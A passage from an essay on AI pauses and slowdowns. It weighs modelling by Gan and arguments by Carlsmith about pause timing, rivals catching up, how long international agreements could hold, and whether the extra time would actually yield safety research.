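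Catching up after a pause could also be dangerous. The essay *AI pause will likely backfire* attributes almost all of the catastrophic risk from misalignment to fast takeoffs, in which capabilities improve in sudden jumps. It argues that a pause would probably do harm if it made such jumps more likely. Researchers would have less time to learn from each level of capability before the next arrived.

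Gan's calculations give this only partial support. Even if safety research achieves nothing, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by almost five percentage points, because the lab later passes through the dangerous levels more quickly. The same pause raises the risk if it begins after about month 13. But Gan assumes that the danger of moving to a stronger model depends on how much stronger it is, not on how suddenly it arrives, and the essay disputes this. If sudden jumps are especially dangerous, catching up after an early pause could also raise the risk.

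Developers could avoid the jump by continuing to hold capabilities research back after the pause. Carlsmith would rather have restraint continue at every level of capability, with developers moving to the next level when they can show that it is safe enough. He thinks it is misleading to imagine one long pause followed by an unchanged race.

### Rivals catch up

A slowdown could also end early because a rival is about to overtake. In a scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Catching up takes longer than six months because most of the follower's early progress (81%) comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and these run out as the gap closes. A leader that stops alone could therefore gain up to a year of research time, but it would have no lead left by then.

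If both countries stop, the pause can last only as long as they trust each other. Both keep adding chips, so the longer the pause lasts, the faster a country that secretly restarts could reach the frontier. After 24 months, the follower would need less than six months to catch up instead of 12, leaving the other side little time to respond. In Gan's example, keeping such an agreement stops being worthwhile for both countries after about 19 months, or 25 months if each can verify that the other is doing its share of safety research.

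Nineteen months is slightly longer than the 17.2 months the halvings take at best, but much shorter than the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's plan for 2040. For that pause to last, monitoring would have to be cheaper or responses faster. The exact number of months depends on made-up values for what each country gains and what monitoring costs, but growing computing power is a problem whatever those values are.

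Rivalry between companies also shortens the available time. In Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, three competing labs reach top-expert-level AI in 18 months. They would take 69 months if they all followed the rule that best served their joint interests. A lab that adopts the slower pace alone gains much less time, because its rivals slow down only partly. This suggests that an industry acting together could easily gain a year or two, and helps explain why Anthropic's own steps gain days or weeks.

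Carlsmith adds that limits on chips won't hold everyone back forever, because better methods let developers do the same work with less computing power. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half.

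That is a serious problem for a pause of several decades. But Carlsmith thinks a large group of countries could be reasonably confident of holding back dangerous AI for at least a few years, and considers those years the most valuable for alignment research. Secret projects would probably also improve their methods more slowly if a pause left them with few chips for experiments, though AI systems that do research could speed them up.

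Carlsmith also questions whether rivals are bound to race. Suppose a country expects a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the rival races, the country has a reason to race too. But if the rival holds back, racing would add 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, so holding back can be the better choice even if no one enforces an agreement. Carlsmith acknowledges that the argument fails if one side doesn't believe in the danger.

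### Researchers might waste the time

Extra months are useless if researchers don't learn much in them. *AI pause will likely backfire* accepts that some good work would get done during a pause, but doubts that the field as a whole would be better off. Researchers might learn little if they needed more capable models to make progress, or if the rules stopped them from experimenting with the models they had.

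A slowdown can raise the risk of catastrophe if safety research makes no progress during it. In Gan's scenario, cutting capabilities research to 7.7% of computing power for the whole period would then raise the risk by about five percentage points, because people spend longer with each dangerous model and are no better protected from it. The harm disappears once safety research is productive enough. At a quarter of the productivity the scenario assumes, the same cut, combined with a safety share of 25%, lowers the risk by about 15 points.

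Carlsmith replies that a slowdown should be designed around research. He thinks the extra time should go mainly to alignment work on real AI systems, including work done by AI systems, and he criticises plans that only ban development. He also thinks governments should keep weighing the benefits of each further delay against its drawbacks. If a year of slowdown produced little, they could end it or let developers build somewhat more capable models for researchers to study.

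Somebody has to make sure that the promised resources reach the researchers, which reportedly didn't happen with OpenAI's Superalignment team. It is also hard to tell safety research from capabilities research, as Gan points out, so a lab could report that it had moved most of its chips to safety while continuing to make its models more capable. The slowdown would then gain less research time than anyone outside the lab believed.
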